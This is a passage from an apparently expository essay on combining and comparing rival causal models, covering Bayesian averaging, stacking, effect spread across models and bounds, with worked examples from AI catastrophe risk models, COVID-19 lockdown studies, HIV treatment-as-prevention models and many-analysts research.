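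Stacking avoids this by choosing the combination of models that would have predicted best, usually by testing it on data not used to fit them. Here it would give the first forecaster a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6, for a combined forecast of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60 percent. Bayesian averaging weights each forecaster by the probability that they are right, assuming that one of them is. Stacking doesn't need that assumption because it chooses weights only by how well the mixture predicts, so two wrong forecasters can correct each other.

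Knutti and other climate scientists have also used weights that reward both skill and independence. One version is

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

where Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The top of the fraction shrinks for models that fit badly, and the bottom grows for models that have near-copies. If three models fit equally well but two are identical and the third is very different, the twins get 25 percent each and the third gets 50 percent. The analyst has to choose the two σ values, which set how bad a poor fit is and how close two models must be to count as copies. Different choices can give quite different weights.

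### When the data cannot change the weights

None of these methods can use the data to choose between observationally equivalent models. Such models give the data the same probability, so P(D | M) cancels out of the Bayesian formula and each model keeps its prior weight.

For the exercise survey, let w be the prior weight on the model in which exercise improves mood. The rival model, in which mood drives exercise, gets 1 − w. The averaged effect is then 0.5w + 0 × (1 − w) = 0.5w. An analyst who starts with w = 0.1 gets 0.05, and one who starts with w = 0.9 gets 0.45. The difference comes entirely from their prior opinions about the direction of causation, and a survey of a million people would not change either answer.

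(There is a technical exception. If the analyst's prior assumptions about the numbers inside each model are mismatched, the two models can give the data different probabilities and the weights will move. But the movement comes from those assumptions, not from evidence about which way causation runs.)

Stacking also can't find a best mixture of two models that always predict the same data, because every mixture predicts equally well. The skill part of the climate formula is equal for both models too. The independence part might even count them as duplicates, because their output without the intervention is identical, although they disagree about the intervention's effect.

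### When every model is wrong

Averaging works best when models err in different directions. The squared error of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the models' squared errors minus the weighted variance of their estimates. It therefore never exceeds the models' average squared error, though it can exceed that of the best model. Suppose two models give estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 for an effect. With equal weights, the average is 0.2, and if the true effect is also 0.2, the errors cancel. If the true effect is 0.6, the average is too low by 0.4, and no weighted average of the two estimates can exceed 0.3.

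AI risk models may well err in the same direction. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' work noted that modellers can cover only a fraction of the ways AI might cause a disaster, which means many current methods may give lower bounds on the risk. If so, averaging their estimates would also understate the risk.

Stacking can correct errors in the models' predictions, but the correction may not carry over to the effects of an intervention. Suppose the forecaster who always gives 30 percent believes that cloud seeding (spraying particles into clouds to make them rain) would add 10 percentage points to the chance of rain, while the other thinks it would do nothing. With the stacked weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the average effect of seeding is 4 points. The weights make the forecast of ordinary rain exactly right, but they came from 100 days without seeding, so they don't show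 which forecaster is right about its effect.

### Does averaging over causal structures help?

Kaptein compares averaging with the usual practice of picking the most probable structure. He considers a person who must choose an action without knowing which of two variables causes the other. Averaging means choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, with the loss under each structure weighted by that structure's probability.

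He identifies three conditions under which this is worthwhile: the structure is quite uncertain, the best action differs greatly between structures, and a wrong action leads to a large loss. Suppose the ideal size of a programme is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is half the squared distance from the ideal. If the programme has a 60 percent chance of working, picking the likelier structure and building at size 1 gives an expected loss of 0.20. Averaging over the structures and building at size 0.6 lowers the expected loss to 0.12. With a 95 percent chance, the losses are 0.025 and 0.024, so averaging is hardly worth the effort.

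Kaptein then ran 6,400 simulations, with samples of 10 to 500 cases. Averaging reduced the mean loss by 0.103 overall. The reduction was 0.144 with one method of estimating each structure's probability and 0.062 with the other. It was smaller in larger samples, where the direction of the arrow was clearer, and about half as large when acting was expensive.

These tests were favourable to averaging in several ways. A coin flip chose the true structure, which was always one of the two candidates, and the data contained curves or uneven noise that can reveal the direction of causation. As the paper describes it, the scoring also counts the cost of acting twice, first in calculating the ideal action and again in the score. This rewards small actions, which helps averaging when acting works under the likelier structure, because averaging then makes the action smaller. It hurts averaging when the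 other structure looks likelier, because picking that structure means doing nothing while averaging still means acting a little. With a true effect of 2 and the higher cost, a person who correctly picks the true structure and takes the ideal action has a loss of 0.46, while a person who averages with 60 percent confidence takes a smaller action and has a loss of 0.21. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from the scoring rule, although the simple example above shows that averaging can help without it.

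Kaptein also explains how averaging can fail. If the estimated probabilities are badly off, picking one structure may work better. Averaging also does badly when intermediate actions are useless. If a large push in one direction is best under one structure and a large push in the opposite direction is best under the other, averaging may lead to doing almost nothing, which fails under both.

With more than a few variables, the main obstacle is the number of graphs. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, avoid listing them. They generate many artificial datasets, each from a random graph with random equations, and simulate interventions in each. They then train a neural network to predict the result of an intervention from data generated without it. With enough training, the network's predictions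 approach the Bayesian average over all the graphs, although it never computes a weight for any graph.

They first tested the network on two variables whose Bayesian average they could calculate exactly. Its answers converged on that average as the samples grew. But when the data were not enough to tell which variable caused the other, the answers stayed some distance from the truth no matter how large the sample was. Adding five observations from a real intervention brought the answers closer to the truth.

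The next test of the method used three variables and artificial data from either random smooth curves or random neural networks. The table shows each method's error in predicting the results of interventions, so lower scores are better.

| Test data | Trained on the same kind | Trained on the other kind | Trained on both | Best rival that averages over graphs | Rival that picks one graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
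| Smooth curves | 563.9 | 678.0 | 583.9 | 628.5 | 749.4 |
| Neural networks | 527.9 | 608.3 | 531.0 | 588.0 | 815.6 |

Picking one graph did worst on the smooth curves. On the neural-network data, it did better than one of the four competing methods that average over graphs, the one that scored 851.2, and worse than the other three. The new method did best when its training data resembled the test data, but worse than the best competing averaging method when the two differed. The mix of graphs and equations in the training data acts as the prior weights, so a user who applies the trained network to a new problem adopts those weights, perhaps without knowing it.

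The method also beat its rivals on artificial data with 20 to 40 variables. On real measurements of 11 proteins in cells, it scored 998.9 against 1,000.9 for the strongest rival, with margins of error above 100 on both, so that test was a tie. Like most work of this kind, the method assumes no hidden common causes, which few people would assume about AI policy.

### Weather forecasts and catastrophe forecasts

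For AI, the case for ensembles comes mainly from Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants largely agreed that the field will need many models instead of one. One reason is that different questions call for different models. For example, a model built to show whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard would work best. This is a good reason to build both models, but not to average them.

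The other reason is uncertainty about structure. The researchers suggest averaging the results of rival models as well as comparing them. They cite weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower prediction intervals than the raw ensemble.

The comparison with weather is weak, however, because weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. In the rain example, 100 days were enough to favour one forecaster by 6,200 to 1. If one model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent, then after ten years without a catastrophe, weights that started equal would have shifted only to about 48 percent for the first model and 52 percent for the second. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the second model by 20 to 1. A catastrophe would settle the question, but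 too late for the answer to be of much use.

Weather records also test what forecasters want to predict. Even a long record of quiet years would test only the baseline risk, not the effect of a safety measure. Two models could predict the same annual risk but differ on whether monitoring reduces it. Their weights would then stay at their starting values, as they did in the exercise survey.

Modellers can test some parts of an AI risk model against data and weight them accordingly. Jackson and colleagues point to trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, which modellers could compare with their own estimates for that step. For the rest of the model, someone has to choose the weights by judgement. Workshop participants liked the idea of a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together results from independently built models. But they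 worried that AI developers would press such a body to play down the risks, as some governments have done with climate change. That pressure would bias the forecast wherever data cannot correct the weights.

Comparing models is useful even when there is no defensible way to average them. When two models give different answers, an analyst can look for the assumption responsible. Jackson and colleagues add that agreement between models should raise confidence, but this holds only to the extent that the models are independent.

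### Changing the structure of an AI risk model

The modeller who found the eleven AI risk models also tested how much their shared structure mattered. Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities that people build powerful AI, that it is hard to align, that it seeks power, and so on, but leaves out when these things happen. The modeller turned it into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic. Each step takes time, and whichever outcome comes first decides the future.

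The numbers came from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. To isolate the effect of the new structure, the modeller kept Carlsmith's steps as far as possible and held their probabilities at the survey averages. Only the timing varied across thousands of simulated races. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 percent to 6.7 percent.

The typical survey answers put catastrophe around 2054 to 2057 and the solution to alignment in 2060, so a model that used only typical dates would place alignment shortly after catastrophe. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to come first, and the race model includes those futures. The overall gain in safety is less than 3.1 points, because the race model assigns a good part of that probability to other disasters that happen first. The modeller acknowledged further weaknesses, including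 the assumption that researchers solve alignment in a single step that removes the risk entirely.

An earlier analysis by the same person kept Carlsmith's structure and varied only the numbers. It used answers from 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. In each of 5,000 simulations, it picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the results. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent of them gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The headline figure was 1.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent when the modeller ignored the uncertainty. (That analysis started from a higher figure than the race model did, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.)

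The drop to 1.6 percent looks larger than it is because it comes from using the geometric mean of the odds, which very low values pull down sharply. For risks of 50 percent and 0.1 percent, that method gives about 3 percent, but a person equally likely to face either risk has a 25 percent chance of disaster. The ordinary average is the right measure of an expected effect, and in the modeller's own account it stayed at perhaps 15 percent. When the numbers for the steps are drawn independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, so uncertainty about them cannot change the expected risk.

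Treating the draws as independent is itself a doubtful structural assumption. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, yet most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and both values are equally likely. The average probability that both steps happen is 0.25 if the two probabilities are unrelated, but 0.41 if they are always high together or low together. The modeller acknowledged that the method fails when the answers are linked like this.

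The estimate changes even more if the steps lead to safety instead of catastrophe. In Carlsmith's model, several things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe may instead be the default, so that several things must all go right to avoid it. Suppose there are six steps, each with a probability of 60 percent. The risk is about 5 percent if all six must happen for a catastrophe, and about 95 percent if all six must happen to prevent one. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 50 percent, which reflects only the choice of weights.

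The choice of structure also determines which interventions can affect the forecast. Nothing in Carlsmith's model depends on time, so an analyst could represent a one-year delay in building AI only by guessing new probabilities for the steps. In the race model, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have more time to solve alignment. Each year of delay raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, although the modeller doubted the model was good enough to support that figure.

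## Measuring the spread and comparing it with the effect

Models that disagree about how dangerous the world is may still agree about what a measure would change. In an invented example, one model puts the risk of a disaster at 60 percent without a safety measure and 50 percent with it. A second puts it at 10 percent without the measure and 8 percent with it. The measure lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in the first model and by 2 in the second.

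An analyst who pools the forecasts before subtracting will get a very different answer. The pool without the measure contains 60 and 10, and the pool with it contains 50 and 8. Subtracting the first model's 60 from the second model's 8 suggests that the measure lowers the risk by 52 points, and subtracting the second model's 10 from the first model's 50 suggests that it raises the risk by 40 points. Both results are wrong because they compare forecasts from different models. The first model predicts a reduction of 10 points, and the second predicts a reduction of 2.

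Charts make this error more likely. Both models in this example predict an improvement, but a chart would show one band of forecasts from 10 to 60 percent and another from 8 to 50 percent. Because the bands mostly overlap, a reader might conclude that the forecasts leave it unclear whether the measure works.

### Subtracting within each model

The remedy is to subtract within each model first and compare the results afterwards. If Y₀ is the outcome without the measure and Y₁ is the outcome with it, the variance of the effect across models is

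Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the models that predict a high risk without the measure also predict a high risk with it. In the example, with equal weights, the variance is 625 without the measure and 441 with it, and the covariance is 525. The variance of the effect is therefore 625 + 441 − 2 × 525 = 16, and its standard deviation is 4 points. Mixing the models at random leaves out the covariance, which raises the variance to 1,066 and the standard deviation to about 33 points, about eight times the correct value.

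The same advice applies within a single model that involves chance. Suppose a simulation is run 1,000 times without a measure and 1,000 times with it, and ends in disaster in 10 percent of the first set and 8 percent of the second. If the two sets use different random numbers, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The modeller can instead pair the runs, using the same random numbers with and without the measure. If the measure prevents some disasters and causes none, only 20 of the 1,000 pairs will differ, and the standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

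Pairing does not remove every disagreement about the baseline. In the example, the measure lowers the risk by 17 percent of its original value in the first model and by 20 percent in the second, yet the absolute effects differ fivefold. Conversely, if the first model predicted a fall from 60 to 58 percent, both models would give an absolute reduction of 2 points but relative reductions of 3 and 20 percent.

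Relative effects are often enough to choose between two measures against the same risk, since both share the same baseline. Deciding whether a measure is worth its cost requires the absolute effect. Someone willing to pay only for a reduction of at least 5 points would adopt the measure under the first model and reject it under the second, even though the relative effect is nearly the same under both.

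### Disagreement within models and between them

Each model's effect is itself uncertain, because its parameters are. The total variance of the effect has two parts:

Var(Δ) = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(Δₖ − Δ̄)²

Here wₖ is the weight of model k, Δₖ is its average effect, σₖ is the standard deviation of the effect within that model, and Δ̄ is the weighted average of the Δₖ. The first sum is the average variance within models, and the second is the variance between their means.

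Suppose the first model's effect of −10 has a standard deviation of 3 points from parameter uncertainty, and the second model's effect of −2 has a standard deviation of 1 point. With equal weights, the average variance within the models is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, and the variance between them is 16. Differences between the models therefore account for 76 percent of the total variance of 21. An analyst who reported only the first model's uncertainty would give a standard deviation of 3 points instead of about 4.6.

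The split depends on the model weights, so any problems with the weights affect it too. If the first model gets 90 percent of the weight and the models themselves stay the same, the variance within the models rises to 8.2 and the variance between them falls to 5.8, so structure accounts for only 41 percent of the total variance.

### What to report

A comparison should list every model's effect, because the average is −5 points whether all the models give about −5 or half give −10 and half give zero. It should also give the spread, the share of models that agree on the sign, and the standard deviation across models divided by the size of the mean effect.

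In the example, the spread is 8 points and the mean effect is 6 points, so switching models changes the forecast by more than adopting the measure does. The standard deviation is 4 points, or 0.67 of the mean effect. Both models forecast that the measure helps, which the spread alone does not show.

The spread also tends to grow as models are added to the ensemble, even if the new models are no more unusual than the rest. If forecasts are drawn from the same normal distribution, two will lie 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, while the highest and lowest of twelve will lie 3.3 apart. A spread from twelve models is therefore not directly comparable with one from two. The standard deviation depends much less on the number of models.

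Agreement on sign ignores size, so an effect of −0.01 points counts as much as one of −10. Dividing the spread by the mean effect works badly when the mean is close to zero, as in a well-known comparison of climate models.

### Mechanisms that nearly cancel

*Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) compared climate models' forecasts of the "Zero Emissions Commitment", the change in global temperature expected after net carbon dioxide emissions stop. The average across the models was near zero, but some predicted further warming and others cooling.

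Two opposing processes produce this result. The oceans and plants go on absorbing carbon dioxide after emissions stop, which cools the planet. But the deep ocean is still catching up with past warming, and as it does so it draws less heat from the surface, which warms the air. If one model gives 0.5 degrees of cooling and 0.4 of warming, and another gives 0.4 of cooling and 0.5 of warming, they differ by only a tenth of a degree on each process. One nevertheless predicts cooling and the other warming. (These figures are invented.)

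Even a small commitment matters for climate policy. At the time of the comparison, the world had warmed by about 1 degree, leaving about half a degree before the 1.5-degree target. A commitment of 0.1 degrees would have used up a fifth of that.

However, the commitment is not an intervention effect in the sense used here. It compares the temperature decades after emissions stop with the temperature on the day they stop. The effect of stopping is the difference from a world in which emissions continue, and continuing emissions are the main cause of present warming. Suppose every model agreed that continued emissions would add 1 degree over fifty years, and their commitments ran from −0.3 to +0.3 degrees. The effect of stopping would then run from −1.3 to −0.7 degrees. The spread is still 0.6 degrees, but every model now agrees that stopping helps, and the spread is smaller than the average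 effect. (In reality, the models would also disagree about the warming from continued emissions, which could widen or narrow the range, depending on the covariance.)

The choice of comparison can therefore determine whether the models seem to agree. Some models may predict that outcomes will improve after a measure is introduced and others that they will worsen, even though all predict that outcomes would be worse without the measure than with it.

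### Measures that arrive together

In March 2020, European governments closed schools, banned public events and ordered lockdowns in quick succession. The Imperial College model in which lockdown was the most effective measure had to estimate how much of the fall in transmission was due to each. It assumed that each measure cut transmission by the same proportion in all 11 countries, but it also added a separate effect for whichever measure came last in each country.

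Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the model's code and examined its results for Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. The model estimated that banning public events had cut transmission there by 71 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 59 to 81. For each of the other ten countries, it estimated average cuts of less than 2 percent from event bans and about 82 percent from lockdown. It would be a strange coincidence if event bans worked well only in the one country without a lockdown. The researchers suspected that the model attributed most of the reduction in transmission to whichever intervention came last.

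They tested this by changing the definitions slightly. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the date of the ban on public events. Sweden also moved high schools and universities online but kept schools for younger children open, which may or may not count as closing schools. Depending on these choices, the last Swedish measure was the event ban, the school closure or the social distancing advice. Each time, in the model, the last measure accounted for most of the fall in transmission, and the modelled epidemic followed much the same course.

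The model's developers replied that they had been unable to separate the effects of the individual measures, except to find that lockdown had a stronger effect than the others. They maintained that the measures together had brought the epidemic under control. Soltesz and colleagues also accepted that the measures had helped to reduce the spread of the virus, but disputed how much each one, including lockdown, had contributed.

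Models can predict the same effect for a package of measures but very different effects for each measure in it. Suppose that in one model lockdown halves transmission and an event ban does nothing, while in another the ban halves it and lockdown does nothing. The spread for each measure is 50 percentage points, but the spread for the two together is zero. A minister could rely on these models when deciding whether to impose both measures, but not when deciding which one to lift first.

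The effect of the whole package is also hard to estimate if people would have changed their behaviour anyway. Chin and colleagues fitted three models to data from 14 European countries over two periods. The Imperial College model used the measures, the second used data on people's movements instead, and the third combined the two. In the combined model, banning public events helped but lockdown had no consistent effect, so adding movement data removed the Imperial College model's main conclusion.

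The second model fitted the data best, but this does not prove that lockdowns did nothing. People may move around less because the government orders them to or because they fear the virus. A model can predict transmission very well from movement without showing how much of the fall in movement the orders caused, which is what a government needs to know for the next epidemic.

*Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* reports a similar problem in the United States, where three common methods gave quite different estimates from the same epidemic data. Methods that did not explicitly compare places with and without a measure tended to overestimate its effect, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily at about the same time. In effect, these methods assumed that nobody would have reacted to the epidemic without orders.

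Some findings were less sensitive to structure. Sharma and colleagues took two existing models, built six variants with different structural assumptions, and tested how well each model predicted data from countries not used to fit it. Closing schools and universities together had a large estimated effect in all eight models, and the additional effect of stay-at-home orders was modest. This comparison tests only the assumptions that differed among the eight models.

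### A well-specified measure with a direct effect

Models of HIV treatment agreed much more closely in one comparison. Antiretroviral drugs suppress the virus, which keeps patients alive and makes them far less likely to infect others. For *HIV Treatment as Prevention* (2012), Eaton, Johnson and colleagues invited modelling groups to simulate the same treatment programmes in South Africa, and twelve took part. Some of their models tracked individuals and their relationships, while others used equations for whole groups of the population. Six of the twelve models represented age in some way.

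In the main scenario, 80 percent of infected people eventually started treatment, on average a year after their immune cell count fell below a set level. After three years, 85 percent of patients were still on treatment. Each group compared this programme with a run of its own model in which nobody received treatment. After eight years, the rate of new infections was 35 to 54 percent lower with the programme, depending on the model. This spread of 19 percentage points is about half the size of the smallest effect.

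Comparing levels would have hidden this agreement. In the models of the national epidemic, the rate of new infections among women in 2012 ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 per 100 person-years without treatment. A 35 percent cut would lower the highest rate to about 1.7, the same as the lowest rate without treatment. The trends without treatment also differed. Between 2012 and 2050, new infections hardly changed in some models and fell by more than 45 percent in others.

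The models may have agreed on the effect because they used similar assumptions. A randomised trial and studies of couples had already shown that treatment greatly reduces transmission, and most of the models assumed a reduction of at least 90 percent. Eaton and colleagues had also fixed who would get treatment, when they would start and how many would drop out. The remaining task was to calculate how a known effect on individuals would spread through a population.

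The models agreed less about the distant future. By 2050, the predicted reduction in new infections ranged from 32 to 74 percent, though one model stopped at 2040. For a more ambitious programme that treated nearly everyone with HIV, three of nine models predicted that new infections would fall below 0.1 percent a year by 2050, the researchers' threshold for eliminating the epidemic. A fourth predicted 0.13 percent, so a small difference in the forecast changed the answer to whether the programme would eliminate the epidemic.

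The amount of treatment needed to prevent one infection also varied more between models than the benefits did. In the main scenario, preventing one infection over eight years took about 6 person-years of treatment in the most favourable model and almost 19 in the least favourable. In the four models with the highest figures, older people transmitted the virus less, so treating them prevented fewer infections. An official might therefore be confident that the programme would work but still not know whether it was the best use of the money.

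Eaton and colleagues could not trace most of the disagreement between models to particular assumptions. They expected treatment to work better in models where more transmission happens late in an infection, after people qualify for treatment. But differences in the amount of late transmission explained only 20 to 40 percent of the variation between models, depending on who qualified. They then had the modelling groups repeat some runs on the artificial assumption that treated patients never infect anyone or drop out. The effect grew in every model, but the estimates were no closer together.

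Five groups modelled a more realistic scenario, forecasting how many infections South Africa would avoid by 2016 if it expanded treatment faster. In their baseline, 2 million adults would start treatment over five years. The table shows the infections avoided if that number rose to 3 million or 3.9 million. The last four rows are calculated from these results, with each model weighted equally.

| Model | 3 million start treatment | 3.9 million start treatment |
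|---|---|---|
| Bendavid | 64,000 | 270,000 |
| CD4 HIV/ART | 327,000 | 506,000 |
| Eaton | 111,000 | 310,000 |
| Goals | 187,000 | 419,000 |
| Granich | 225,000 | 521,000 |
| Mean effect | 183,000 | 405,000 |
| Spread | 263,000 | 251,000 |
| Standard deviation between models | 92,000 | 101,000 |
| Standard deviation / mean effect | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All five models predict that both expansions prevent infections. The spread is larger than the mean effect for the smaller expansion and well below it for the larger one. The ratio in the last row would have stayed at 0.50 if every model's effect had grown in the same proportion, but the mean more than doubled while the spread hardly changed. Some of the spread may come from the inputs, because the groups made their own assumptions about dropouts and how ill patients were when they began treatment.

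Only one group fully analyzed uncertainty about both the epidemic and the treatment. Its 95 percent interval for the main scenario contained the central estimates of all eleven other models. So, at least for this question, parameter uncertainty within one model structure was wide enough to span the differences between structures.

The models could still all be wrong in the same direction. Every one assumed that people would not take more sexual risks once treatment became available. Nearly all based the infectiousness of newly infected people on two analyses, and both of these relied mainly on a few couples in Rakai, Uganda. (Later evidence on how well HIV models predicted the results of such programmes comes in a later section.)

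### Same data, different analysts

A modelling group makes hundreds of small decisions that never appear in a causal diagram. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) measured how much such decisions can affect results. They gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. To remove any incentive to find something striking, they promised coauthorship to everyone who completed the task, whatever the result.

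The teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. A quarter showed a statistically significant fall in support, 17 percent showed a significant rise, and the rest were not clearly different from zero. The teams also drew 89 overall conclusions, since some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that these data could not test it.

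To explain the variation, Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. These decisions explained only 2.6 percent of the variance in the estimates. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2 percent, and about 95 percent remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attributed most of the unexplained variance to idiosyncratic decisions.

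The 2.6 percent covers only the analytic choices the researchers could identify and fit into their statistical model, so it is not the share of the variation that came from all analytic choices. The unexplained part would include the effects of unusual choices and of combinations of choices that matter only together, as well as statistical error.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, argued that there was little variation to explain. In 90 percent of the estimates, a one-unit increase in immigration changed support by no more than 0.037 standard deviations in either direction, less than a fifth of a conventional "small" effect. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant, so nearly identical estimates can look contradictory.

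After removing statistical error, Mathur and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the true effects lay within 0.014 standard deviations of zero. If the true effects and the estimates have distributions of the same shape, real differences between the analyses account for (0.014 / 0.037)², or about 14 percent, of the variance in the estimates, and statistical error accounts for the rest. The study's organisers, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), accepted in *Reply to Mathur et al* that the effects were consistently small, but pointed out that almost a third of the teams' conclusions had supported the hypothesis, which shows how strongly social scientists still rely on statistical significance.

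The teams may also have disagreed partly because they were estimating different effects. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, noted that the study tested several hypotheses. The teams could use six measures of policy support, on subjects ranging from jobs to housing, and at least two measures of immigration. Immigration might well affect support for unemployment benefits differently from support for pensions, so two teams could report different effects and both be right.

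This dispute shows a limit of dividing the spread by the mean effect. The estimates in the immigration study lie on both sides of zero, so the ratio is very large, yet nearly all of them are too small to matter much. It is therefore also useful to compare the spread with the smallest effect that would change a decision. If a government would act only on an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more, almost every analysis in the study would lead it to the same decision.

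Other studies of this kind found much more disagreement. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reviewed 86 sets of results, mostly from psychology. Each set isolated one source of variation by changing only the population, the design of the study or the analysis. They used the same variance split as above, with separate studies in place of models. If σ² is the variance within studies and τ² the variance between them, their measure is

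H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

H is the factor by which a researcher should multiply the usual standard error to include variation between studies. In the disaster example, where the two parts were 5 and 16, H would be √(21 / 5), or about 2. The last column of the table converts each median into the share of total variance that lies between studies, 1 − 1/H².

| What varied | Sets of results | Median H | Share of variance between studies |
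|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 14 percent |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 | 91 percent |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | 94 percent |

The figure for analysis rests on only five sets of results from three papers, and the immigration study is not among them. One of the five had an H of 12.69, which dropped to 2.72 when Holzmeister and colleagues removed two outliers. Analysts who share a dataset share its sampling error, so the method understates their disagreement. But critics say such studies overstate the disagreement by leaving the research question vague. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that allowing for variation between designs and analyses would roughly double the usual standard error, but they think it is too early to recommend a fixed multiplier.

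The evidence on study design comes from experiments and is cleaner, though it rests on two papers. One of them, *Competition and moral behavior*, randomly assigned participants to 45 experimental designs that all tested whether competition affects moral behaviour. Randomisation made the groups comparable, and one version of the analysis used the same method for every design, but the results still varied more than chance could explain.

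H compares the variation between studies with sampling error, so a large H does not by itself mean that the spread exceeds the effect. A very large sample makes sampling error tiny, so H can be large even when the studies differ by amounts too small to matter. For the design experiments, Holzmeister and colleagues also report the variation in absolute terms. The median standard deviation between designs was 0.23, on a scale where 0.2 counts as a small effect. If the average effect were 0.2 and the designs' true effects followed a bell curve, about one in five would be negative.

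### When the spread exceeds the effect

The spread is most likely to exceed the effect when the effect is a small difference between two large, opposing effects. Suppose a safety rule prevents 10 accidents a year and causes 8, and models' estimates of each number vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The net benefit is 2 accidents, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.8²), or about 1.28, which is 64 percent of the benefit. If the rule caused only 2 accidents, the net benefit would be 8 and the standard deviation about 1.02, or 13 percent of the benefit. The second net benefit is much easier to forecast, even though the models are equally good in both cases.

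A longer horizon widens the spread between forecasts when differences compound. If two models disagree by 1 percent a year about how fast infections grow under a programme, their forecasts differ by about 8 percent after eight years and 46 percent after 38. The HIV models' forecasts diverged between 2020 and 2050, but compounding is probably only part of the reason, since four of the models predicted a weaker relative effect by 2050 and seven predicted a stronger one.

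Models can also disagree about how people will react, especially if people would have acted without the measure. The models then have to forecast what people would have done without it, which nobody can observe and which data on behaviour under the measure can't replace. Researchers had directly measured the crucial link for HIV treatment, the drug's effect on the virus, whereas forecasts for lockdowns depended on how an order would affect the behaviour of millions of frightened people.

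Forecasters can sometimes choose a question on which the models agree, such as the effect of a package of interventions instead of each part, a percentage instead of a number of cases, or the effect over the next eight years instead of the next 38. This is legitimate as long as the decision depends on the answer. The twelve HIV models agreed well enough to support expanding treatment in 2012, but they disagreed about whether treatment alone would end the epidemic by 2050, so a government counting on that would have had to choose one model over the others.

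## Deriving bounds on the effect

The twelve HIV models predicted that treatment would cut new infections by 35 to 54 percent after eight years. Calling those figures bounds adds the claim that the true effect lies between them. An analyst could defend that claim by arguing that the models cover every serious possibility. Alternatively, the analyst could set the models aside and work out which effects are consistent with the data and a few stated assumptions.

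### What the lowest and highest models guarantee

A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it or higher than the highest. If the model weights wₖ are never negative and add up to 1, then

min Δₖ ≤ Σₖ wₖΔₖ ≤ max Δₖ

where Δₖ is the effect in model k. Analysts who disagree about every weight must still accept this range. In the exercise survey, the averaged effect was 0.5w, so it lies between 0 and 0.5 whatever anyone thinks of the two models.

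The weights add up to 1 only if the analyst assigns no probability to models outside the set. An analyst who sees a 5 percent chance of something none of the models includes, such as factory managers dropping their own checks once an inspector is due, has only 95 percent to divide among the models.

Let e be the share of belief that lies outside the set, and let L and U be the lowest and highest effects that are logically possible. The expected effect then lies between

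(1 − e) min Δₖ + eL and (1 − e) max Δₖ + eU

In a hypothetical case, everyone agrees that the risk of a disaster is 20 percent without a safety measure, and the models' predicted effects range from −10 to −2 percentage points. The measure can't lower the risk by more than 20 points or raise it by more than 80, so L is −20 and U is +80. If e is 10 percent, the lower bound is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −11 points, and the upper bound is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 80 = +6.2 points. The bounds therefore allow for an increase in risk, even though every model predicts a decrease.

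If m is the smallest benefit in any model, the upper bound reaches zero when e = m / (m + U), and the bounds then no longer determine the sign of the effect. Here that happens at e = 2 / 82, or about 2.4 percent, which is much less than 10 percent.

The problem is worse for rare disasters. If the baseline were 1 percent and the models predicted the same proportional reductions, the effects would run from −0.5 to −0.1 percentage points, while the measure could raise the risk by as much as 99 points. With an outside share of only about 0.1 percent, the bounds would no longer show whether the measure raises or lowers the risk. Few people could honestly claim more than 99.9 percent confidence in a set of models of an unprecedented event.

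These limits are extreme, since +80 means the measure makes disaster certain. An analyst with good reason to think the measure could raise the risk by at most 5 points could still determine the sign of the effect until e reached 2/7, or about 29 percent. Evidence about how badly a measure could backfire may therefore be more useful than another model that predicts a benefit.

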